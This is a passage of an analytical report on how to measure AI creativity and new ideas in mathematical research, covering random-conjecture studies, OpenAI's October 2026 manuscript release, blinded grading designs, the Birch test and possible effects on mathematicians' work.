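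In total, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the model that produced each solution then reviewed it, and about 105 of the 125 (84 per cent) passed. No expert verified the solutions. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates of newly solved problems.

### A scale for novelty

The team also had a model judge how novel each counterexample was, on a scale with four levels:

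- **Off-the-shelf:** a specialist would have it on a standard list of things to try.
- **Standard construction:** a specialist could get it from off-the-shelf examples by the usual methods of the field.
- **Nontrivial modification:** its ingredients are known, but it needs a choice or combination that a specialist would not find by routine search.
- **Genuinely novel:** nobody could reduce it to known ingredients.

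The third level is close to creativity as defined here. The fourth sets a stricter standard than our definition of a new idea, which allows new combinations of old parts. The unit distance counterexample would probably count as a nontrivial modification, since its ingredients were well known.

About 60 per cent of the reviewed counterexamples from the first two passes were off-the-shelf, and the rest were standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six were nontrivial modifications. None of the counterexamples reached the top level.

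Astra Pro worked on a different set of conjectures from the earlier models, so the results don't show whether it is more creative. Suppose 50 of the conjectures are false, and 40 of those have a standard counterexample. If the earlier models find all 40, any counterexample Astra Pro finds in the third pass has to be less obvious, even if it is no more creative and succeeds only because it is another try. Astra Pro also had two earlier attempts to build on. Running it alone on all 200 conjectures would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

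The grader also changed, because a new copy of the model that found each counterexample graded it. Astra Pro graded the third pass and the GPT-5.6 models graded the others, and Astra Pro may simply grade more leniently. The sample is also very small. Five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

### Counterexamples to loose wording

Some of the counterexamples refuted only the wording of a conjecture. For example, "every finite group contains an element of prime order" fails only for the trivial group, which has just one element. An author could easily forget to exclude that case, and pointing it out would not refute the intended claim.

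The models used the trivial group to refute a conjecture in number theory and a one-vertex graph to refute another conjecture. The graph was labelled a "literal counterexample" in the answer. Other answers listed changes that would rescue the conjecture. According to the reviewing models, a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes probably relied on imprecise wording. One review described a counterexample to a geometric conjecture as exploiting a missing hypothesis.

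The models had been instructed to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended. But authors often state their assumptions elsewhere in a paper or leave them out, and Jenne and colleagues found it hard to extract all of them automatically. A counterexample to the literal statement can still help an author correct it, but counting it as a refutation inflates the score, and a Lean check would not reveal the problem.

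Recent conjectures may also be easier to settle than people expect. Mathematicians sometimes publish a conjecture that nobody has seriously tried to prove, or one they expect to be settled soon. If a model refutes such a conjecture with a standard example, it may be that nobody had checked that example before.

### Proofs, definitions and partial progress

Many of the proofs were not very original either. In nine cases, a later paper or a revision of the original paper had already settled the conjecture, although three of those nine proofs included an independent argument. Others followed easily from known results. The team thought some proofs were original, but its members were not specialists in the relevant fields.

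Across the three passes, 340 of the 410 responses (83 per cent) introduced no definition of their own. The same was true of 47 of the 55 proofs and 53 of the 70 counterexamples. This suggests that the models did little theory building, but the study has no human baseline. A short counting argument like the one for the Erdős–Sós conjecture needs no new definition, and some definitions are only abbreviations.

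The third pass gives some evidence about endurance. Seven of its 11 proofs built on the earlier attempts, and the other four took a different approach. So a model can sometimes continue unfinished work, although nobody tested whether a fresh start with the same budget would have worked as well.

Unresolved responses were hard to judge. They often seemed close to a solution, and the median one contained between five and eight statements with proofs, depending on the pass. But neither the length of a response nor the number of statements it proved predicted success in the next pass. According to one third-pass response, the central inequality in the previous attempt was false.

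### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model got some result on 9.3 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved, which is 6 per cent of the problems the model tried. The model solved special cases of another 27 per cent of the 372.

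Disclosing the total number of problems tried answered one of Tao's complaints about AI announcements. For the ten results OpenAI had announced in August, outsiders had only rumours of that number. theHigherGeometer (2026), for example, repeated a rumour on Mastodon that the company had tried about 500 problems. But the total doesn't show how OpenAI chose the problems or which kinds the model failed on.

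Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized in Lean 300 main results from the release's 719 manuscripts, or about 42 per cent. The percentage of problems may differ, since one problem can have several manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

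OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Experts had barely started reading the manuscripts, so three withdrawals out of 722 do not show that the error rate is low.

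The sign error also shows that the results are not independent. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and this proof relies on two other new results in the release. An error in either could invalidate this proof. Counting all three as separate successes makes the evidence look broader than it is.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. By contrast, 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about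 $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem with a result.

OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the others, readers can't tell whether the model found the right approach quickly or tried hundreds of ideas first. The ten may also be unusually tidy or impressive, since nothing suggests that OpenAI picked them at random.

### The zero-free strip

One of the most important results in the release concerns the zeta function. Its nontrivial zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the line in the Riemann hypothesis runs down the middle of this strip, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin region at each edge, which gets narrower further up. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about 1/2, none of them has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result excludes a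 quarter of the strip.

This limits how irregular the primes can be. The number of primes below x is now known to differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). When x is 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, out of nearly 2 × 10²² primes. The Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to about 10¹². The model also proved the same bound on zeros for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

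Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented, but they quote a verdict of "nothing much", with a question mark, on its originality. The 199-page manuscript contains a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of various primes, but its stated main contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari, however, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

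These views are compatible, because a result can be important even if its proof contains few new ideas. Combining known methods can still be creative, as it was in the unit distance disproof.

The result's importance also changed six weeks later, when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded the strip's bound for the zeta function. The strip is also a poor example of what a typical attempt can do, since OpenAI said the result did not come from its standard procedure.

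### What mathematicians made of it

In an early reaction, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The blog Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send in their gut feelings for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought of the zero-free strip as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found that the group theory section covered almost all the major open problems in the field. Henry Wilton said the quality of the writing seemed to vary wildly and that checking and digesting the proofs would take months.

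These comments are better evidence of the importance of the problems than of the ideas in the proofs. Wilton had not yet read any of the proofs in detail, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release that apparently no human had understood more than a few of them, if any. People who volunteer a reaction within days are also unlikely to be representative of mathematicians.

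Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat up close, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and both solutions drew on that paper and a later extension of it. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". By the definitions used here, they could be creative even if the trick was not a new idea. A study would also have to decide whether to count the trick once or twice.

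The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may contain a better candidate for a new idea. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can get closer to the best answer than a well-known method does. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, told Aaronson that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", a way of representing information so that a quick test can detect errors. Moshkovitz thought the paper was impossible to read without AI help, and suspected that a proof using a more natural code might also exist, in which case the new code may not be essential.

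### Why the two sets differ

A simple comparison of the success rates gives an absurd result. The models in the random sample proposed solutions to 62.5 per cent of their problems, while OpenAI's stronger model got results on 9.3 per cent. The two projects differed in almost every other way:

| | Random sample | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 200 recent conjectures | About 4,000, chosen by OpenAI |
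| Models | Three GPT models | One unreleased model |
| Effort | About $3 for all three passes | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Checking | Another copy of the same model | Lean for 300 main results |
| Failures | Counted in each pass | Only a total |
| Counterexamples | 56% of proposed solutions | 21% of problems with results |

The choice of problems alone could explain a gap this large. A system that solves 60 per cent of easy problems and 5 per cent of hard ones would solve 54.5 per cent of a list that is nine-tenths easy, but only 10.5 per cent of a list that is nine-tenths hard.

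Selection may also explain the difference in counterexamples. Mathematicians have usually tested a famous conjecture against all the standard examples, so any remaining counterexample is hard to find. In the random sample, counterexamples fell from 60 per cent of solutions in the first pass to 35 per cent in the third, once the easier conjectures were solved. The 21 per cent in OpenAI's release continues this pattern. It also shows that AI's successes now extend well beyond the examples and counterexamples that Gowers noticed among the most famous results up to August.

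Neither set gives a rate of new ideas. The random sample has a clear denominator, but models did the grading for novelty, and only on the counterexamples. OpenAI's release includes some enthusiastic judgments from experts, but nobody graded all 372 results by the same standard. Multiplying the share of novel solutions in one set by the success rate in the other would not give that rate, because the two figures describe different problems.

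### Measuring a rate of new ideas

A better study would draw problems at random from two lists, one of recent conjectures and one of long-standing problems, and report the results separately. Before running any model, the researchers would publish their selection and ask the mathematicians who posed the recent conjectures to correct any loose wording. Each model would then attempt every problem with the same tools and budget, and the researchers would publish all the attempts, including the failures.

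The sample would have to be large because new ideas are probably rare. If one problem in a hundred leads to a new idea, a sample of 200 has a 13 per cent chance of producing none. With 1,000 problems, the researchers could expect about ten new ideas, and finding ten would put the true rate between roughly 0.5 and 1.8 per cent.

After Lean or referees confirmed a solution, at least two specialists would grade it independently, tracing its steps to earlier work, as was done with the unit distance disproof. They would name any new idea so the researchers could tell when several solutions used the same one.

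The graders would also need to see human solutions to similar problems, without being told which were which. An editor could put all the solutions into the same format, since poor writing and odd citations might reveal the AI ones. The graders would then guess whether a human or an AI wrote each solution. If they were right nearly every time, the blinding would have failed. The human solutions would have to be new or unpublished, because specialists would recognise well-known ones.

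Even then, the comparison could favour people. Mathematicians seldom publish trivial counterexamples, such as the trivial group, so published human solutions are more original than human attempts in general. One remedy is to compare them only with AI solutions that the graders considered worth publishing. If 12 of 100 human solutions and 10 of 100 AI solutions contained a new idea, the difference could easily be chance, but a difference of 12 to 1 would be much harder to explain that way.

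Suppose the system solves 100 of the 1,000 problems and the researchers add 100 human solutions. If two specialists each spend a day on every solution, at $500 a day per specialist, the grading costs $200,000. That is slightly less than Epoch AI spent on all its attempts at the Erdős problems with Astra.

Mathematicians could save work by starting with the results they already have. They could draw 60 at random from the 372 problems for which OpenAI has results and have experts grade the solutions. If six solutions contained a new idea, the estimated rate would be 10 per cent of the problems with results, or about 0.9 per cent of the 4,000 that OpenAI tried. Jenne and colleagues plan to release their models' responses, so experts could also regrade a sample of those counterexamples to see how often the models had misjudged their novelty.

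## Tests of posing problems and building theories

Every test so far gives the system its question. Mathematicians also have to find questions and make definitions, and there is no accepted way to test whether AI can do this. In June 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposals for an experiment to measure this ability, so First Proof continued to test proofs.

These tests are hard to grade partly because they have no answer key. A definition can't be marked right or wrong the way a proof can, only more or less useful. For example, nothing in logic forbids counting 1 as a prime. Mathematicians leave it out because 6 would otherwise be 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and the theorem that every number splits into primes in only one way would need an exception.

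The value of an idea can also take decades to become clear. The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls that the teenage Gauss studied tables of primes in the 1790s and guessed that there are about x/log x primes below x. The proof came in 1896, after others had developed the complex analysis it needed. A referee in 1800 could have checked the guess against the tables but could not have foreseen where it would lead. Experts also have different tastes, so two who fully understand a conjecture may still disagree about its value.

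*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests whether a model can pick out a paper's main results from its other results. Mathematicians usually state their main results in the introduction, which provides the correct answers, so a model that does well partly matches their judgement of what is interesting. One check used 1,418 papers newer than the judge model, so it could not have memorised them. But recognising the main results of a finished paper is much easier than asking a good new question.

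### 665 problems in geometry

The DeepMath team, which had earlier tested models on constructing examples, asked for new problems in its March 2026 study, *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* One model wrote a problem and explained why it was good. A second model checked whether the problem was sound, unsolved and not a known theorem, and sent back criticism until the problem passed. Both were versions of GPT-5. Their instructions described a good problem as deep, simple to state and able to connect different fields, and gave the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture as examples.

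The team chose 200 research directions in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and asked for five problems in each. That should make 1,000 problems, but the paper reports 665 and does not explain the difference. It says "human verification" found that many of the problems were unknown to experts and had unique research value. It does not say who the judges were, how many problems they read, what standard they used or how many problems passed. There were also no human-written problems for comparison.

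The paper prints two of the problems, and both have quick answers as worded. They concern exotic spheres, which have the same topology as ordinary spheres but on which calculus works differently. The first problem is whether an exotic sphere can be the "soul" of an infinite space with no negative curvature, and how few extra dimensions that space can have. A soul is a finite core that captures the shape of the whole space, as a circle does for an infinite cylinder. In 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found an exotic sphere with no negative curvature. That sphere is the soul of the infinite cylinder over it, so the answer is yes, with one extra dimension. The problem also covers twisted versions of the cylinder, which this example does not settle, but its wording treats the two questions as equivalent.

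The second problem is whether the space of all geometries without negative curvature on a sphere can have a different shape for an exotic sphere than for the ordinary one. A 1974 theorem of Nigel Hitchin implies that some nine-dimensional exotic spheres have no such geometry. Their space is therefore empty, while the ordinary sphere's is not, so the answer is again yes. The problem was presumably meant to exclude this case, just as many of the 200 random conjectures were meant to exclude trivial ones. The second model was supposed to catch such flaws.

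Each problem also came with a promotional description, such as the claim that solving the first "could redefine our understanding" of part of the subject. Anyone who reads the description along with the problem is partly judging the description. The team found the problems "not so exciting" and noted that none was like the Poincaré conjecture, though very few problems posed by humans are either.

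### Blind ratings, before and after the work

Researchers in language processing have run a much better controlled comparison. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, reviewed the proposals blind. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

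The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. The 49 writers on average placed their idea only in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, and 37 of them thought of it on the spot. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each put near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

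The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about a hundred hours carrying one out. Reviewers then read the resulting papers blind.

| Average score, out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
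| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 ideas, the final differences could be due to chance. The model dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting lesson is that a high rating for an untested idea shows that it appeals to experts, not that it will produce good results.

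A mathematical version could mix AI conjectures with conjectures from recent papers, have specialists rate them blind, and then pay other mathematicians to work on a random sample for a hundred hours each. The second round of reviewers should do more than count solutions, because an easy conjecture may be dull and people may learn a lot from one they don't solve. Low ratings would be weak evidence against the system, since experts can be slow to accept unfamiliar ideas. Most of Lobachevsky's contemporaries, for example, ignored or mocked his geometry.

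A company could raise its scores by training a model on reviewers' preferences, or by generating thousands of ideas and having a human expert choose among them. Rating ideas one at a time also hides repetition. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' ideas cluster around particular patterns and are less diverse than those in human papers. The reviewers should therefore judge sets of ideas as well as single ones.

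### The Birch test

The Birch test applies only to conjectures. Participants in a 2023 research programme in Cambridge proposed it half-jokingly and named it after Bryan Birch, who helped discover a famous conjecture in the early 1960s by plotting computer data. According to Yang-Hui He, one of the organisers, the AI's discovery must be automatic (made without human interference), interpretable (concrete enough to state as a conjecture) and non-trivial (hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on).

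One of the nearest misses concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, one can count the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. For p = 5 there are seven such pairs, two more than p. Number theorists study the difference between this count and p for many primes at once. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in the average of these differences over many curves of the same rank, a measure of how many solutions in fractions a curve has. As p grows, the averages rise and fall in waves that resemble a flock of starlings, hence the name. Standard tools for interpreting machine-learning models can detect the pattern.

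The murmurations conjecture is non-trivial, because number theorists are still working on it, but it fails the first condition because people steered the discovery. An earlier discovery about knots, by a team at DeepMind, fails the third condition, non-triviality, because the team proved it. In November 2026, Yang-Hui He wrote that no major AI conjecture had yet met all three conditions.

The test becomes harder to apply as AI improves. If one system makes a fascinating conjecture and another proves it the same day, mathematicians have no time to work on it. The third condition would be better if it depended on whether mathematicians wanted to know the answer, rather than on how long the question stayed open.

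The first condition is also unclear. *Mathematics* (2025) says that people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. Taken literally, this rules out every current system, since people chose its training data. A looser reading would let researchers heavily steer a system and still call the result automatic.

A conjecture that passed the test would show that a system had noticed something mathematicians cared about but had not asked for. It would not show how often the system does this, because the system might have made a million other conjectures that nobody wanted. No conjecture has passed so far, but this is only weak evidence that systems can't produce one, partly because mathematicians need time to take up a conjecture.

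A formula could score conjectures without that wait. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) represents conjectures as points in a space and scores a machine-made one by its position relative to known ones. Such a score is easy to game with reworded old conjectures if it rewards closeness to the known ones, or with nonsense if it rewards distance from them.

### A model that stops in 1930

Researchers can roughly check a model's ability to find important ideas by testing it on past ones, because we now know which of those mattered. They could train a model only on texts written before one of these ideas appeared and see whether the model finds it. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, calls models with this kind of date limit "vintage". One such model is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*,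 it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

Alan Turing's 1936 definition of computation would be a natural target for these tests. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a procedure that decides whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. Producing such a procedure would show that it exists, but showing that none exists requires a definition of "procedure" that covers every possible one. Turing based his definition on a clerk who calculates by fixed rules. The clerk reads one symbol at a time, may change it, moves to a neighbouring symbol, and is always in one of a limited number of mental states. Turing then proved that no process of this kind can do what Hilbert and Ackermann wanted.

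The wording of the prompt would largely determine what a success meant:

| Prompt | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Find a procedure that decides whether a logical statement is valid. | Nothing; it even suggests the wrong answer |
| Is there such a procedure? Prove your answer. | The answer might be no |
| Define "procedure" precisely enough to prove that none exists. | The answer, and the need for a definition |
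| Describe a clerk who calculates by fixed rules as a mathematical object. | The main idea |

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) argues that Turing's original step was to treat the clerk's work as something mathematics could study. On this view, a model that succeeds only with the last prompt has done the work that came after that step. Testers should fix all the prompts in advance and report the results for each. Otherwise they could keep rewording the question until the model succeeded.

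The graders would have to accept other good answers. Alonzo Church also settled Hilbert and Ackermann's question in 1936, using a definition of computability that looks very different from Turing's but turned out to be equivalent.

Success with the first or second prompt would be strong evidence that a system can reach a new concept without having read about it. The main worry would be later text leaking into the training data, such as a 1960 preface in a reprint of a 1925 book. Failure would be much harder to interpret. Hilbert and Ackermann wrote in German, so an English-only model may have learned too little of the relevant logic. A useful control would be to give the model logic problems that people had solved by 1930, with the solutions kept out of its training data. If it failed those too, its failure on Turing's problem would be only weak evidence that it can't reach new concepts.

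The date limit is also imprecise. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model with a nominal limit of 1840 by measuring how well it predicted accounts of different years. Its predictions worsened gradually, starting before 1840, because many of the court chronicles in the training data stop in 1820. A model with a nominal limit of 1930 may likewise have learned much less about the logic of the late 1920s than that date suggests.

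Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, ran a small version of this kind of test with the number zero. They trained small models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13 and held back every problem in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer. The training data still included the digit 0 in answers such as 10. The models could not solve the held-back problems, but they succeeded when the experimenters withheld other digits in a similar way. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and models first trained on English needed about half as many. All the models were about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the failure is little evidence of what larger models can do.

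Training a large model from scratch for every discovery would be expensive. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) instead made existing models forget 20 well-known algorithms and then set them tasks that called for each one. For 9 of the 20, none of the three models recovered the algorithm without hints. But the models may not have forgotten the algorithms completely, and the tasks had efficiency requirements that matched the missing algorithm, which gave them a clue. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove the technical terms from known discoveries and present them as puzzles. This is cheaper still, but the puzzle's author knows the solution and may build it into the question, as in the last prompt about the clerk.

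### Counting later use

Mathematicians can also wait to see whether anyone uses an AI system's concept. Within a week, two mathematicians had used the criterion behind OpenAI's non-sofic group to build more such groups. Number theorists have worked on the murmurations for longer, but the credit for that discovery belongs partly to people.

A fair count would include only independent groups that need the concept for a theorem, a proof or a new question, not those that just cite it. The researchers would also need a comparison group, such as all the concepts that human authors introduced in the same field in the same month. Most of those probably go unused too, so a result of 3 AI concepts in use out of 100 might be poor or normal.

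Wide use would be the best evidence that a concept is valuable, but low use in the first few years would prove little. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his work on equations, now the basis of a large part of algebra, did not appear in full until 1846. Counting how often mathematicians used it in the ten years after his death would have missed its value.

Counts are also easy to inflate. A company could release hundreds of papers that use its own system's concept, and a famous company's concepts will get more attention than a graduate student's. As AI writes more of the literature, evaluators will have to decide whether to count use by other AI systems. They could report it separately, because a concept can help machines find proofs without helping people understand anything.

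### Whether models build theory

Gangloff argues that current models are good at finding witnesses, meaning single objects that settle a question, but do not create theories that reorganise a subject. The theory of equations shows the difference. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations can still be solved with roots, such as x⁵ = 2, which the fifth root of 2 solves, but others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, cannot. Galois explained why, which a longer list of examples would not have done. He attached to each equation a group of permutations of its solutions and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved with roots.

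Gangloff thinks that systems such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can search for and score candidates, but only after someone else has decided what type of object to look for, such as sets or sequences. Gangloff admits that this is a conjecture based on the pattern of results so far. Part of that pattern has changed since the paper appeared in August 2026, because AI has helped to prove very general theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. But people had posed those questions, and most answers to the 200 random conjectures introduced no definitions.

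The main reply is that people have mostly asked AI for proofs. Yang-Hui He points out that AI's results have been concentrated in combinatorics and number theory because those were the problems people fed in. AI may likewise have produced little theory because people have seldom asked for it. Developers also train models with rewards for answers that a computer can check, which favours proofs over definitions. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compared AI and human papers on the same problems and found that the AI papers emphasised solving the problem at hand and connecting ideas from different fields more than the human papers did. One would expect the first tendency from a system told to solve a problem, whether or not it could build a theory.

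This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain everything. Galois developed a new branch of algebra while working on an old question, though nobody had asked him for one. A system with a talent for theory should sometimes do the same while looking for a proof. When the DeepMath team did ask for something other than proofs, the results were disappointing, although the models predated the advances of mid-2026.

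*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July that AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. Yang-Hui He is neutral, but sees no reason why the creativity that solves open problems could not also lead to new fields.

An experiment could test whether models have produced little theory so far because of what people have asked them to do. Researchers could give a model 50 related theorems, ask for definitions that would simplify the whole subject, and measure how much those definitions shorten the proofs of 50 other theorems the model had not seen. Suppose those proofs take 10,000 lines with the existing definitions. If they take 6,000 with the model's, plus 500 to set the definitions up, the model has found something that the theorems have in common. A second copy of the model would get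 the same theorems and budget but be asked only for proofs. If only the first copy produced useful definitions, it would seem more likely that the lack of theory so far was a result of what people had asked for.

Even this test could reject an excellent theory. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) uses scheme theory, which rebuilt algebraic geometry in the mid-twentieth century, to show that organising a subject can require new concepts and change its central questions. Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators needed well over a thousand pages for its foundations, and much of its value lay in questions that nobody could have put on a list of 50 theorems beforehand.

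## What results would say about the work of mathematicians

Mathematicians want to know which parts of their job AI will take over and which parts it will make more valuable. Measurements of endurance, creativity and new ideas give part of the answer, but the answer also depends on how the parts of the job affect one another.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. AI replaces people at a task when it does the task well enough for less money. It complements them at the remaining tasks if the job still needs those tasks and people still do them better or more cheaply.

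Suppose a research project takes a mathematician 100 hours, half of them spent proving the result, and AI makes proving ten times faster but changes nothing else. The table shows the hours for this case and two less favourable ones.

| Task | Without AI | Proving ten times faster | Same, but half the AI proofs are wrong | Same, but AI proofs take twice as long to check and understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
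| Choosing the question | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Proving | 50 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Checking | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Understanding and writing up | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 80 | 95 |

In the simplest case, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast, not ten times. In general, if a task takes up a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

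When s is one half, this factor cannot exceed 2, even if proving takes no time. The tasks that AI does not speed up also become more valuable. An hour saved on checking used to shorten the project by 1 per cent and now shortens it by 1.8 per cent.

If half the AI proofs are wrong, the mathematician has to check two on average to get a correct one, so the project takes 80 hours. If the proofs are right but twice as hard to check and understand, nearly all of the gain disappears.

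Whether mathematicians lose work also depends on demand. At 55 hours per project, someone who works 2,000 hours a year can finish 36 projects instead of 20. If universities and funders want all 36, nobody loses a job. If they want only 20, the work takes 1,100 hours, 45 per cent less than before.

### What each pattern of abilities would leave to people

A system with high endurance and low creativity could carry out a long calculation or formalize a known proof, but someone would have to tell it what to try. Good approaches would then be scarce, so a mathematician with more ideas than time would gain, and one whose strength is working through intricate arguments would lose the most. Such a system would take over the work of keeping every part of a proof in mind at once, which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalls as taxing in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026).

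If the system were also creative, but only on problems that people gave it, finding the approach would take little effort too. People would still have to choose the questions, make the definitions and decide which results deserve attention. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the First Proof organisers, told Johnson that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but it probably isn't an interesting question. Even when a proof takes little effort to produce, a dull theorem still takes 40 hours to check, understand and write up in the example above. Mathematicians who mostly solve problems posed by others would face the most competition.

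If AI were strong in endurance, creativity and new ideas, no stage of research would need a person because AI lacked the ability. People might still do some of the work if they were cheaper, but that looks unlikely when GPT-6 Astra attempted ten First Proof problems for $36. The scarce tasks would be those that by their nature need a person, such as understanding a result or deciding what people want to know. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians should claim the role of deciding what people want to know, and that asking only what will happen to mathematics treats them as spectators.

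The results so far best fit a system that is creative when given a problem. AI has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and found a short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, but nobody has shown that it chooses good problems. There are hardly any sound tests of problem choice, so a mathematician would be unwise to plan a career around AI being bad at it.

### How many papers use AI

Abrishami (2026) reports in Epoch AI's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, when 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

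Figures on AI use in mathematics papers measure what authors disclose, which may differ a lot from what they do. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 new arXiv papers in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in mid-September. In 53 (35 per cent), the authors said they had used AI for the mathematics. In another eight they mentioned only uses such as language editing or figures, in six they said they had used no AI, and 85 papers had no statement. AI could therefore have been used for the mathematics in anywhere from 35 to 91 per cent of the papers, depending on how many of those 85 involved it.

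Some of the rise since April may also come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI. For each of the 152 papers, De Bie emailed the authors to ask for a statement, and several promised to add one. Springer plans to require statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026, so disclosure will probably jump even if nobody changes how they work. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants all journals and conferences to require detailed statements. De Bie recommends that authors name the lemma AI worked on and say whether they used AI to explore, prove or review. Researchers could then see which tasks AI is taking over.

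The number of papers has also risen. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts 743 combinatorics submissions to arXiv in July, compared with 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025, but warns against reading this as a doubling of discoveries. Another measure is the number of problems solved from a fixed list. Mathematicians solved 13 of Ben Green's 100 open problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved by mid-August 2026, two of them with AI, if half of a two-part problem counts as one. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that time would be about one in nine. The count stops before the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's October release, so it is little guide to the pace since then.

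### What AI speeds up

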